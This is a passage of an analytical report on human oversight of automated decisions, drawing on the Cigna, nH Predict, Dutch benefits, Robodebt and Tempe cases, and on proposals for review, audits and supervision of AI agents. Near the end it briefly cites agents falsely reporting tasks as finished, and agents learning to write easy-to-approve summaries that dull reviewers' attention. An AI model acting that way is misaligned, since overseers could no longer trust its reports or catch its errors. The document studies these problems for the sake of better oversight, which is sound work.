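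The directors clearly did not meet the knowledge condition. They may have been free to leave a claim unsigned, but nothing on the screen could have given them a reason to. Cigna also sent them a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared, so it held them accountable for speed.

Cigna's managers knew much more about what the refusals would do. According to a 2014 presentation, adding a nerve test to the list would let Cigna refuse an estimated 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, which would save about $2.4 million but "create a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. According to another document, an estimated 5 per cent of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal, which for the nerve test means only about 890 appeals a year. Some executives had wondered whether the whole process was legal, and a former official said the legal department approved it.

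Van Terheyden did appeal, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on the grounds that his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he was deficient. This doctor had looked at the case and gave a reason, so he was answerable in a way the first signer was not, but the reason was bad. An independent reviewer sided with van Terheyden seven months after the test, and Cigna eventually paid.

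Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete" and said the process speeds up payments. Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, quotes the company as saying PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". The company also says that nobody is denied care, because the review happens after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra when it refuses a claim. In its formal reply to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

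Calling the list an algorithm makes little difference to the signer's responsibility, because she knows equally little about the patient either way. Cigna would have a better defence if comparing a claim with a list required no medical judgement, as with our insurer's plain exclusions, but then a doctor's signature would have been unnecessary.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, arguing that its policies promised them a decision by a medical director. Cigna replied that its doctors did use the process to make these decisions. The judge rejected this reading of the policies in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that a medical director does not make a decision just because she "pushes the button" on one made by an algorithm. He added that doctors who spend 1.2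 seconds on a request allegedly can't even oversee the algorithm.

The judge had to assume at this stage that the patients' allegations were true, so he did not find that Cigna had done these things. He did find that PxDx played no part in denying the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, because Cigna provided evidence of this and the plaintiffs had none against it. Patients who get a vague letter can easily be wrong about how the insurer reached its decision.

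By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and both sides wanted a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs to file their arguments for a class action. The court had scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. A separate class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. No court has decided whether Cigna broke the law.

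### nH Predict and the 1 per cent target

In 2019 Frances Walter, 85, was in a Wisconsin nursing home with a shattered shoulder. The health news site STAT reported her case in March 2023. A program called nH Predict estimated she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days, and her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th. Her medical notes showed that she was in severe pain and could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's conclusion "at best, speculative" and ruled that it owed her for over three weeks of care. By then she had used up her savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes.

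Cigna's doctors never saw the patient's records. In Walter's case, the notes were available to her insurer and contradicted the estimate. A reviewer who had read them and was free to act on them should have kept approving payment. Either nobody read them properly or the insurer gave the estimate too much weight.

nH Predict comes from naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought. The program compares each patient with about six million earlier ones and estimates how long she will need care. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in a newsletter critical of insurers, describes internal documents setting a target for 2023. Staff had to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the days that the program projected, and those who missed the target risked discipline.

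Suppose the target applied to the average stay and the program projected 16.6 days for every patient. One per cent of that is about four hours, so a member of staff could give about one patient in six an extra day before missing the target, unless other patients left early. If half her patients needed another day, she would have to choose between their care and her job. The target would make her much less likely to depart from the estimate, but she still could, so this isn't quite what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

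The target might also affect a doctor who had never heard of it. If the staff who prepare her files are trying to match the program's estimate, they may leave out evidence that a patient needs more time. The doctor would then mistakenly think she was comparing the estimate with an independent opinion. The reported target cannot explain what happened to Walter, because her case came four years earlier and involved a different insurer.

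The main lawsuit concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and another family sued UnitedHealth in November 2023.

The complaint is the source of a widely repeated claim that nH Predict is wrong 90 per cent of the time. It alleges that about 90 per cent of appealed refusals were reversed, but also that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and we would not know how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong. The newsletter reports that federal investigators found a reversal rate of 97 per cent for appeals involving naviHealth. These cases, like other Medicare appeals, may not be typical,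 but a manager who saw such figures would have had good reason to check a sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

Optum, the part of UnitedHealth that includes naviHealth, says it doesn't use the tool to make coverage decisions. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, published by Becker's, quotes Optum's explanation that the tool is a "guide" to what help a patient may need, and that Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan determine coverage. This could be true of the written procedure but still mislead, because if staff risk discipline for departing from the guide, it may determine the outcome of most cases, as SCHUFA's score did when banks almost always followed it.

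In February 2025 the court let part of the case proceed. According to Midpage's summary, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), the surviving claims are limited to breaches of the insurance documents. So this case, like Cigna's, depends on what the insurer promised its customers about how it would decide. In March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, granting at least part of the patients' requests in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

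UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies nearly all the allegations but admits that UnitedHealth did not cover Lokken's care after the refusal. The court has not certified a class action. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to request certification and said the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may slip, because in September the judge extended the patients' deadline for expert evidence and told both sides to propose other changes.

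### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From about 2005 to 2019, it wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or made them repay far more than they owed. Many lost their savings or their homes.

From 2013 the administration also used a self-learning program to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and an official reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that the official received no information about why an application had scored high. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory and fined the tax administration.

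An official with one of these files knew that the program had rated the parent a risk, but not whether this was because she had claimed an implausible number of hours or because she was not Dutch. Like Herbert with the hiring system, he could check the documents but couldn't judge whether there was a good reason for the rating. Knowing that she was under suspicion may also have led him to read an innocent mistake as fraud.

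Explaining the scores would have solved only part of the problem. A fair-minded official who learned that nationality had raised a score could have discounted the score and complained, but he would still have had little power over what happened once he found a mistake in a family's claim. The administration read the law as requiring parents to repay the whole allowance if they could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs. A family that received €10,000 and could not account for €200 of its own contribution might have to repay the full amount. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019.

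Families also came under suspicion in ways that did not involve the program. In many cases, a team of investigators suspected a childminding agency of fraud, and the administration stopped the allowances of all its clients. People made these decisions, so a better algorithm would not have prevented them.

Some people in the organisation knew that it was treating parents wrongly. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax administration, advised that it had acted unlawfully towards parents in one such investigation and should compensate them. Her superiors, who had the control she lacked, did not follow the advice, and for years nobody acted on what she knew.

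In December 2020, a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). It criticised ministers, officials, the parliament that had passed such a harsh law and the judges who had upheld it. This is the problem of many hands across a whole state. The government resigned in January 2021, although Mark Rutte became prime minister again after the next election. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax administration. The state promised each affected family at least €30,000, but many waited years for a full settlement.

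### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, began as a pilot in 2015. Its main calculation was simple division, and it did not use machine learning.

Australian benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office usually had only the total an employer had paid them over a longer period. The software divided this total equally between the fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and received benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Her annual income was A$26,000, so the software attributed A$1,000 to every fortnight. It treated the A$13,000 attributed to her time on benefits as unreported income and calculated a debt.

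Before the scheme, compliance officers investigated such discrepancies themselves and could ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the department told people to explain the discrepancy online, and if they didn't, it generally used the average. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. A compliance officer could have caught the mistake above with a single payslip, but the scheme saved money by removing that step.

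Robodebt differs from the other cases because most debts had no reviewer who could have been responsible for them. Some staff still dealt with the people affected. In 2017, compliance officer Colleen Taylor warned the head of her department that the scheme was creating false debts, but she couldn't change the process herself.

In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no legal basis for a debt calculated this way. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

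A Royal Commission, which can compel witnesses and documents, investigated who was responsible. Its 2023 report called the scheme "crude and cruel" and traced it to decisions near the top of the public service. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way was unlawful, but the proposal to cabinet did not mention this. The commission found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. She denied intending to mislead anyone.

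In 2024 an inquiry by the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 officials, including Campbell, had together breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Campbell had already left, so she faced no penalty, and nobody still in the service lost their job over the findings. In February 2025 the national anti-corruption commission said it would investigate six people the Royal Commission had referred to it.

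The senior officials met the control and knowledge conditions much better than any reviewer in these cases. They could have stopped the scheme, and they had legal advice about it or could have asked for it. The Royal Commission could show this because it had the emails and drafts of the proposal. Without those documents, the officials might have been able to describe the false debts as a computer error.

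### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the car and take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, published its report the following year. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside crossings.

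The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. The warning therefore sounded with 0.2 seconds left, in which the car travelled about 3.5 metres. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because it could interfere with Uber's own system.

Vasquez had spent much of the journey looking down. The NTSB concluded that she was streaming a television programme on her phone, though her lawyers later said she was only listening to it and was reading work messages on another device. The NTSB said the probable cause was her failure to watch the road, and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed.

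The NTSB also found that Uber had contributed to the crash. The company had not properly assessed the risks of its tests, supervised its drivers or guarded against the tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. A few months before the crash, it had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. It had cameras filming the drivers, but managers rarely checked the footage. The NTSB attributed these failings to an inadequate safety culture and criticised Arizona for weak oversight of the tests.

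Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family and changed its test programme.

Vasquez, whom people often cite as an example of a moral crumple zone, had more control than that label suggests. She could see the road, had a working brake and knew that her job was to use it. If she was watching a programme, she was at fault, much as a driver who chooses to drink is. She may have lacked self-control in Sterz and colleagues' sense, because the work was so monotonous. Uber knew about this problem and removed the colleague who might have helped her. It was fair to hold Vasquez responsible, but she should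 not have been the only one punished.

### Individuals, designers and managers

The table compares the cases. In the two insurance cases it describes what journalists and plaintiffs have reported, which the companies dispute.

| Case | Who reviewed | What the reviewer lacked | Who set the conditions | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna | Medical directors | The patient's file, and time | Executives and company lawyers | Cigna, in lawsuits still pending |
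| nH Predict | Staff and doctors | Freedom to depart from the estimate | naviHealth's managers | UnitedHealth, in a lawsuit still pending |
| Dutch benefits | Benefits officials | Reasons for the score, and power to reduce the demand | Parliament, ministers, senior officials and courts | The government, by resigning and paying compensation |
| Robodebt | Usually nobody | There was no reviewer | Ministers and senior officials | The state, by repaying debts, and some officials |
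| Tempe | The test driver | An early warning and a second person | Uber's managers | The driver in a criminal court, Uber in a private settlement |

One way to separate an individual's failure from the others is the "substitution test", which the psychologist James Reason recommended for accidents. The test is whether another competent, well-motivated person in the same position could easily have done the same thing. If so, there is little point in blaming the individual.

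If Cigna had replaced its medical director with the most conscientious doctor in the country, she would still have seen the same list of mismatches and no files. She could only have signed van Terheyden's refusal or declined to take part in the process, so the failure was mainly one of design and management. The same is true of a Dutch official who had to demand the whole €10,000. The second Cigna doctor, who faulted van Terheyden for having no earlier deficiency, is more at fault by this test, because a careful colleague with the same records would probably have seen that this made no sense.

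By this test, both Vasquez and Uber failed in Tempe. An attentive driver in Vasquez's seat would probably have braked, so her inattention was an individual failure. But Uber employed many drivers. Suppose each of them looks away 5 per cent of the time. If the software misses 100 hazards, we should expect a driver to be looking away for about five of them. Uber couldn't know which driver it would be, but it could have predicted that it would happen to someone, so the same inattention was also a failure of management.

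Design failures and management failures also need different remedies. An engineer could repair software that discards a pedestrian's past movements or divides a year's income equally between fortnights. A scorecard for speed or a target of 1 per cent would distort decisions even if the software worked perfectly. In the Dutch and Australian cases, the most serious management failure came after somebody had pointed out the problem. Palmen, Taylor and the government's lawyers all gave warnings that could have limited the harm, but they had no authority to stop what they were warning about.

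The people who could have changed the process seldom faced personal consequences. The Dutch ministers lost office, though Rutte only briefly, and the Australian officials at least faced public findings about their conduct. Both outcomes followed inquiries that could demand internal documents. Vasquez, who had no say in how many people sat in the car, is the only person convicted of a crime in these cases.

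### How often oversight fails

We can't estimate from these cases how often human oversight fails, because journalists and parliaments investigate when something has gone badly wrong, not when a reviewer notices a mistake and corrects it. When child-protection screeners in Allegheny County rejected faulty scores, we learned about it only because researchers went through the records.

Many failures of oversight also stay hidden. Cigna used PxDx for more than a decade before the public heard about it, and most patients with a small bill never appeal. So investigated cases may overstate the rate of failure, by leaving out successes, or understate it, by leaving out undiscovered failures.

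The cases don't prove that missing files or high quotas caused the failures. Many well-run insurers may also give their doctors little time, and their patients may do fine because the software is accurate. To find out, we would need to compare similar organisations that give reviewers different amounts of time and information. Investigators also know how a disaster ended, which makes the warnings look clearer than they did at the time.

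If the documents that ProPublica describes are accurate, this one case is still enough to show that a doctor's signature on a refusal does not guarantee that any doctor has considered the patient. How many of the refusals were wrong is a separate question, which Cigna could answer fairly easily by having independent doctors read a random sample of 400 of the 300,000 files. That would give the error rate to within about five percentage points. At ten minutes a file, the review would take about 67 hours, which is less time than Cigna's own doctors spent refusing the claims.

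## Proposals for designing review and sign-off

When a law requires a person to approve each decision, it can be easy to comply without reviewing anything. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some protect officials' discretion to depart from the software's recommendations, and others require the official's role to be "meaningful". Green concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies require, and that the policies give systems legitimacy they don't deserve.

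### Making the agency prove its case

Green proposes "institutional oversight," which would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting a program, the agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and that evidence supports the oversight it proposes. The public or its representatives would then review this justification and approve or reject it.

Under such a rule, a public health fund that wanted a doctor to sign every refusal would first have to give doctors files with known answers, allow them two minutes for each, and publish how many wrong refusals they caught. If they caught only three of 12, the fund would have to change the process or give it up. The managers who set the quota would also learn its effects before the first refusal went out, so they would meet the knowledge condition and could not plead ignorance later.

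There is better evidence for the problem Green describes than for his solution. Many experiments confirm that reviewers miss errors, although some reviewers, such as the child-protection screeners in Allegheny County, do notice them. Green's rule allows for this, because an agency with good reviewers could prove that they catch errors. But there seems to be no study of whether agencies make better decisions when they must justify their systems in public. A justification can also mislead, as it did when the Robodebt proposal to cabinet left out the legal advice against the scheme.

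A critic could object that the rule favours whatever the agency did before. An agency with careless or biased caseworkers doesn't have to prove anything as long as it buys no software. If the program is more accurate than the doctors, every month of delay leads to more wrong decisions. The fund could answer this with a small trial that checks the decisions of both against the full files. A private insurer has no electorate to approve its plans, so a regulator would have to approve them.

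### Designing for distrust

Laux also thinks the solution lies in how institutions work, and he assumes that overseers will sometimes fail. Both the people who make a decision and the people who check it afterwards may lack competence or have bad incentives. The insurer's doctor may misread a scan report or earn a bonus for refusals. An auditor may not understand the program, or may go easy on an insurer that can hire another auditor next year. Training would help with incompetence but not with the bonus or the auditor's fear of losing a client.

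Laux borrows his solution from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who described a paradox of democracy. People have good reason to trust a democratic government because its elections, courts and separation of powers are designed for officials who may not deserve trust. Laux derives six principles for AI oversight from this idea: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency.

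At the insurer, justification could mean that doctors give reasons for signing a refusal as well as for overriding one. With periodical mandates, an auditor's appointment would end after a fixed term. With collective decisions, a panel would decide the hardest cases. "Competence" in the fourth principle means legal power, so the managers who set the quota would have no power over appeals. Patients could take a refusal to a court or tribunal, and outsiders could see how often the insurer was wrong.

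These measures would help keep reviewers' intentions fitting and give patients the kind of forum that accountability, as Bovens defines it, requires. They would not show the doctor the surgeon's letter. Laux draws them from democratic theory, not from trials. One experiment also suggests caution about collective decisions, since pairs working as a crew missed as many events as people working alone. Panel members should probably each judge a case on their own before they discuss it.

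Applying these principles of distrust also takes time. If the doctor spends one minute writing a reason for each of 240 decisions, she uses half of her eight-hour day. Laux intends the principles mainly for public institutions. A private insurer might adopt the easier ones, such as publishing a few statistics, and leave out the appeal.

Designers who distrust reviewers might go further and stop them from overriding the machine. Laux notes that some aircraft manufacturers let the automation overrule the pilot to prevent human error, while others let the pilot overrule the automation. When the AI Act was a draft, the European Parliament proposed that overseers should not intervene where this would increase the risks or harm the system's performance. The final Act omits this exception, which would have been hard to apply because a doctor who makes a harmful override usually thinks it will help.

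### Who should counter automation bias

The AI Act requires providers to design systems so that reviewers can remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that this puts too much of the duty on providers, because the bias also depends on the workplace, which the deployer controls. They propose that technical standards refer to current research on the bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable for countering it.

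The insurer's provider could display a list of the hospital's documents next to each summary. It can't lower the quota, but it could state in its instructions that a reviewer needs ten minutes for each file. Article 26 obliges deployers to follow the provider's instructions, so a quota of 240 would then be hard to defend. A provider has little reason to write this, because its customers would need five doctors while a rival's customers needed one. A common standard would remove that disadvantage.

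The proposal serves what Sterz and colleagues call self-control. The European Commission's hiring and lending experiment supports it, because a warning about bias did not help. But the professionals in that experiment also rejected much of the programs' advice, so a standard that dealt only with excessive trust could make reviewers reject more good recommendations.

### Layers of oversight

The 2025 seminar on human oversight at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German research centre, produced a more general framework. In it, Gaube and colleagues separate the task layer, where people and AI do the work, from the oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene. Each layer has its own goals, people, technology and organisation. In their example, radiologists use an AI tool to look for bleeding in head scans. A senior radiologist audits their diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for changes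 in the tool's performance.

They divide the oversight layer further. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks at many outputs and changes the AI system or the way people work with it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. The insurer's doctor provides only real-time oversight. She might correct one patient's refusal, but she couldn't see that the program treats requests on the old paper form more harshly. Hiring a better doctor wouldn't solve this if nobody at the insurer has the job of looking for such patterns.

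Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three increasingly demanding levels of effective oversight. The person may take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or achieve synergy, where the two together do better than either alone. A doctor who takes over files that a program can't process reaches the first level, but she may still miss every error in the files it does process. She achieves synergy if she overrides an accurate program only where she has read a letter it missed. An insurer that advertises "effective oversight" should specify which level it means.

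The framework spreads control and knowledge over several people, which is sensible because no single person has enough of both. It reflects the views of researchers from several fields, who admit that the conditions for effective oversight are not yet well understood. But spreading the work can recreate the problem of many hands if the doctor and the safety officer each expect the other to notice missing letters. Gaube and colleagues therefore want organisations to assign each oversight task explicitly. Somebody must still decide how many errors are acceptable, and Langer and colleagues acknowledge in their seminar report that the law alone can't settle that.

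### Testing the process and testing the results

An inspector visiting the insurer could use a checklist to check whether the doctor has a medical licence, training on the program, authority to override it and ten minutes for each file. Or he could run an experiment to measure how many wrong refusals she catches. Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum discussed this choice in a 2025 paper on compliance with oversight rules. Checklists are simple, but oversight that doesn't work may still pass them. Experiments can show whether oversight works, but they take more resources and depend on the setting, and it is unclear how often to repeat them.

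The checklist closely matches the knowledge and control conditions. But the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study, who had authority and much the same information, could have passed the inspection, and most of them still made decisions worse.

Planting errors is one way to test results. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call these errors "canaries" and suggest that a reviewer who misses them may need a break, different work or more training. Airport security already similarly projects images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The insurer could use old cases with known answers, so that no patient receives a planted refusal. It would also have to include correct refusals, because a doctor who overrode everything would catch every planted error.

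Measuring one doctor's catch rate precisely takes a long time. If she catches six of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from 12 to 54 per cent. If she catches 30 of 100, the range narrows to between 21 and 40 per cent. At two planted errors a day, collecting 100 results takes ten weeks. If the provider updates the program every month, the result will never describe the current version. Five doctors could provide 100 results in two weeks, but these would measure the team as a whole rather than any one doctor.

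The other way is to have a second doctor read a random sample of real files. This is slower still, because if 5 per cent of refusals are wrong, she has to read about 2,000 files to find 100 errors, which takes about 333 hours at ten minutes each. But she can discover kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. If the insurer's managers don't know that the summaries omit scanned letters, they won't plant a case in which a letter is missing.

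Neither kind of test shows who is responsible for a failure. Suppose the doctor misses nine of ten planted errors. The people who designed her job are at fault if she had two minutes and a summary that left out the evidence, but she may be at fault if she had ten minutes and the full file. The insurer needs the test results to know whether oversight works and the checklist to know whom to ask about failures.

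A cheaper method is to watch how reviewers behave. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, whether reviewers disagree with the program less over time, and whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These are only warning signs, since a doctor may also disagree less because the program has improved. Mitchell and colleagues also caution that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people adapt to whatever an employer measures. For example, a doctor who knows the insurer counts the documents she opens can open them without reading them.

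### Paying for enough reviewers

At ten minutes a file, reviewing the day's 240 refusals takes five doctors reading for eight hours without a break. If breaks, phone calls to hospitals and written reasons take up 90 minutes of each doctor's day, each doctor reads 39 files and the insurer needs seven doctors.

Suppose a doctor costs €800 a day. Going from one doctor to five costs an extra €3,200 a day, or about €13 for each refusal. If the five doctors catch nine of the day's 12 wrong refusals instead of three, the insurer spends about €530 for each additional patient who gets the treatment his policy covers. That seems well worth paying for an operation. If they catch only four, the insurer spends €3,200 to help one additional patient, and it should consider spending the money on a program that can read scanned letters instead.

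Nobody knows which of these estimates is closer, because the field studies have not varied how much time reviewers had. The insurer could find out by giving its doctor ten minutes for some randomly chosen files and two minutes for others. She needs more time to know what she is signing, but that may not be enough for her to catch the errors.

If the insurer won't pay for five doctors, it can't let the files wait. One doctor would leave 192 files unreviewed each day. After five days she would be 960 files behind, which is another 20 days' work, and patients may get worse while they wait.

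The insurer could reduce the number of files that need a doctor. Ten minutes of her time costs about €17, so paying for any treatment that costs less than that is cheaper than having her review it. If she reads in full only the 40 files a day that are not plain exclusions, she has 80 minutes left to check eight of the exclusions at random. In ten weeks she would check 400, enough to discover whether the insurer was wrongly classing medical judgements as plain exclusions.

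The insurer could also stop using the program for refusals it can't afford to review. This follows from Green's proposal if the insurer cannot show that its cheaper oversight works. The insurer should not keep the quota of 240 while telling patients that a doctor has reviewed their cases.

One reasonable objection to a strict staffing rule is that a poor health fund might respond by abandoning a program that makes fewer mistakes than its overworked staff, leaving patients worse off. The rule should therefore apply only to funds that claim a doctor is responsible for each refusal. A fund that can't afford the required staff could still use the program, but it would have to protect patients in some other way and be open about doing so.

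### Agents that take many small actions

The staffing calculation works because the doctor reviews separate files. An AI agent instead pursues a goal through a long series of actions, without approval at each step. Suppose the insurer's new agent requests records, sends reminders to hospitals, books assessments and closes incomplete requests, taking 6,000 actions a day. Checking each day's actions for 30 seconds apiece would take 50 hours, mostly spent on trivial ones such as reminder emails.

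In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum and colleagues argue that such checks could also miss the harm. They imagine a research group leader whose AI agent manages her correspondence. It declines some meetings each week, always for a good reason such as a full diary. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision. She would object to this pattern but might approve each refusal individually.

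Baum and colleagues build on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervision, in which a person plans the task, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the outcome. Monitoring is hard to sustain, and constant monitoring defeats the purpose of having an agent. They therefore have the supervisor do most of the work before and after the agent acts, in a repeating cycle of three phases.

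In the specification phase, the supervisor writes a "normative agenda". At the insurer, the head of claims could do this. She would set out the agent's purposes (collect every document relevant to the request), the limits of its authority (never close a request without a doctor's approval), and the considerations it should weigh (patients should not suffer because their hospital is slow). She would also list when it must hand over to a person, such as when a patient reports severe pain.

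In the runtime phase, the agent acts within this agenda. Its training should make it respond to the considerations, while software inside and outside the agent restricts what it can do. In the inspection phase, the head of claims looks for patterns in the records, ideally with help from people the agent affects. She might find that patients of small hospitals wait twice as long as other patients, and then change the agenda.

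This works only if she can express the agenda as reasons that allow for exceptions, since a fixed list of rules won't cover every case. She must also be able to read the records, and her changes must reach the agent quickly. Baum and colleagues try to identify who should answer for a failure in any of these.

| Failure | Example at the insurer | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda doesn't mention slow hospitals | The head of claims |
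| Translation | It does, but the system can't put this in a form the agent can use | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent has the instruction and acts against it | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody reads the records, or nobody could understand them | The head of claims in the first case, the provider in the second |

Harm can also occur when everyone has done their part well. Under Kiener's strict answerability, the head of claims must still explain what happened.

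This approach gives the supervisor control and knowledge earlier, while they can still choose what the agent will do. It therefore fits the tracing principle better than asking someone to approve thousands of actions. Baum and colleagues make a philosophical argument for it but report no trial. They cite a 2026 study by Natalie Shapira and colleagues in which agents sometimes reported finishing a task when they hadn't, so an inspector can't rely on an agent's own account. Baum and colleagues think current agents probably don't meet their requirements, and that organisations should postpone high-risk uses until they do.

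*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, adds that an agent can produce the right output for the wrong reasons, so people need to review how it works as well as what it produces. Some oversight also has to happen while the agent is working. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) lists real-time monitoring and steering alongside later audits. The conditions for handing over to a person in Baum and colleagues' scheme have a similar purpose.

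Baum and colleagues worry that their own cycle could become an empty ritual, and they say their requirements make this easier to recognise but don't prevent it. The head of claims might, for example, update a document every quarter and file an inspection report without any effect on patients. One requirement is that the agent's behaviour must change when the agenda changes, which suggests a test. To check whether the sentence about slow hospitals protects those hospitals' patients, the insurer could delete it in a test copy and see whether the agent starts closing more of their requests.

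Their account also covers only a single human supervisor, not an institution. The head of claims may work under a budget and policies she didn't write that limit what she can put in the agenda. If the board forbids her to let patients of slow hospitals wait longer for their documents, applying the table above would wrongly place responsibility for the specification failure on her alone.

### Keeping reviewers able to review

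The head of claims can write a good agenda only if she understands claims. Mitchell and colleagues argue that working with agents weakens that understanding. They apply an idea that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so she is less prepared for the rare failures that require her to step in.

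They also describe a vicious circle. A person who approves requests all day stops paying attention to them. If developers treat her approvals as a sign of success and use them to train the next version, the agent may learn to write confident, simple summaries that are easy to approve. Such summaries make the next reviewer pay even less attention.

Mitchell and colleagues collect other people's findings and report no trial of their own. Some of the best direct evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, these doctors found at least one growth of the relevant kind in 28 per cent of examinations before AI was introduced and in 22 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain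 part of the fall.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while a long plan is under way. The harm also depends on what the lost skill was for. Staff can forget how to add up bills by hand with little harm if a program does it reliably, but a doctor whose job is to notice when the program misjudges a patient can't do that without the skill she is losing.

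Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular breaks, rotating staff between tasks, and having them do some of the work without AI. The last of these would cost the insurer very little if it already gave its doctors ten minutes a file, because they could decide one file in ten before seeing the program's recommendation and count those decisions towards the day's work. A doctor with two minutes a file has time to sign it but not to practise deciding it.

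These measures help preserve knowledge and self-control over the years. Mitchell and colleagues also want to protect reviewers' intentions by removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and barring people from overseeing outputs they would benefit from approving. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (Crafa and Scantamburlo, 2025) proposes training intentions more directly. Working alone, participants consider a realistic AI system and write down the risk that worries them most and a recommendation. They then listen to what everyone else wrote. Three pilot studies have used the method, with a company, a team of AI researchers and a group of students. The exercise might help the insurer's managers see what a quota does to patients, but caring deeply about patients still wouldn't enable a doctor to read 240 files.

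### Refusing without a signer

The insurer could instead stop asking a doctor to sign refusals. The program would issue them in the insurer's name, the letter would say so, and the insurer would have to compensate every patient it wrongly refused, even if no one was careless. A patient who disagreed could appeal to a doctor who had the full file, could reverse the decision, and had no connection with the people who set the insurer's targets. The insurer would pay for urgent treatment until the doctor decided the appeal.

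This would make the organisation accountable, in line with Pettit's view that a company can be responsible for its decisions. It would also take the doctor out of the moral crumple zone. The plain exclusions are the best place to start, because EU law restricts automated decisions that use health data and California requires a licensed professional to decide on medical necessity.

A real appeal also needs staff. If 12 per cent of patients appealed, as in America's private Medicare plans, the insurer would receive about 29 appeals a day. At half an hour each, these would keep two doctors busy.

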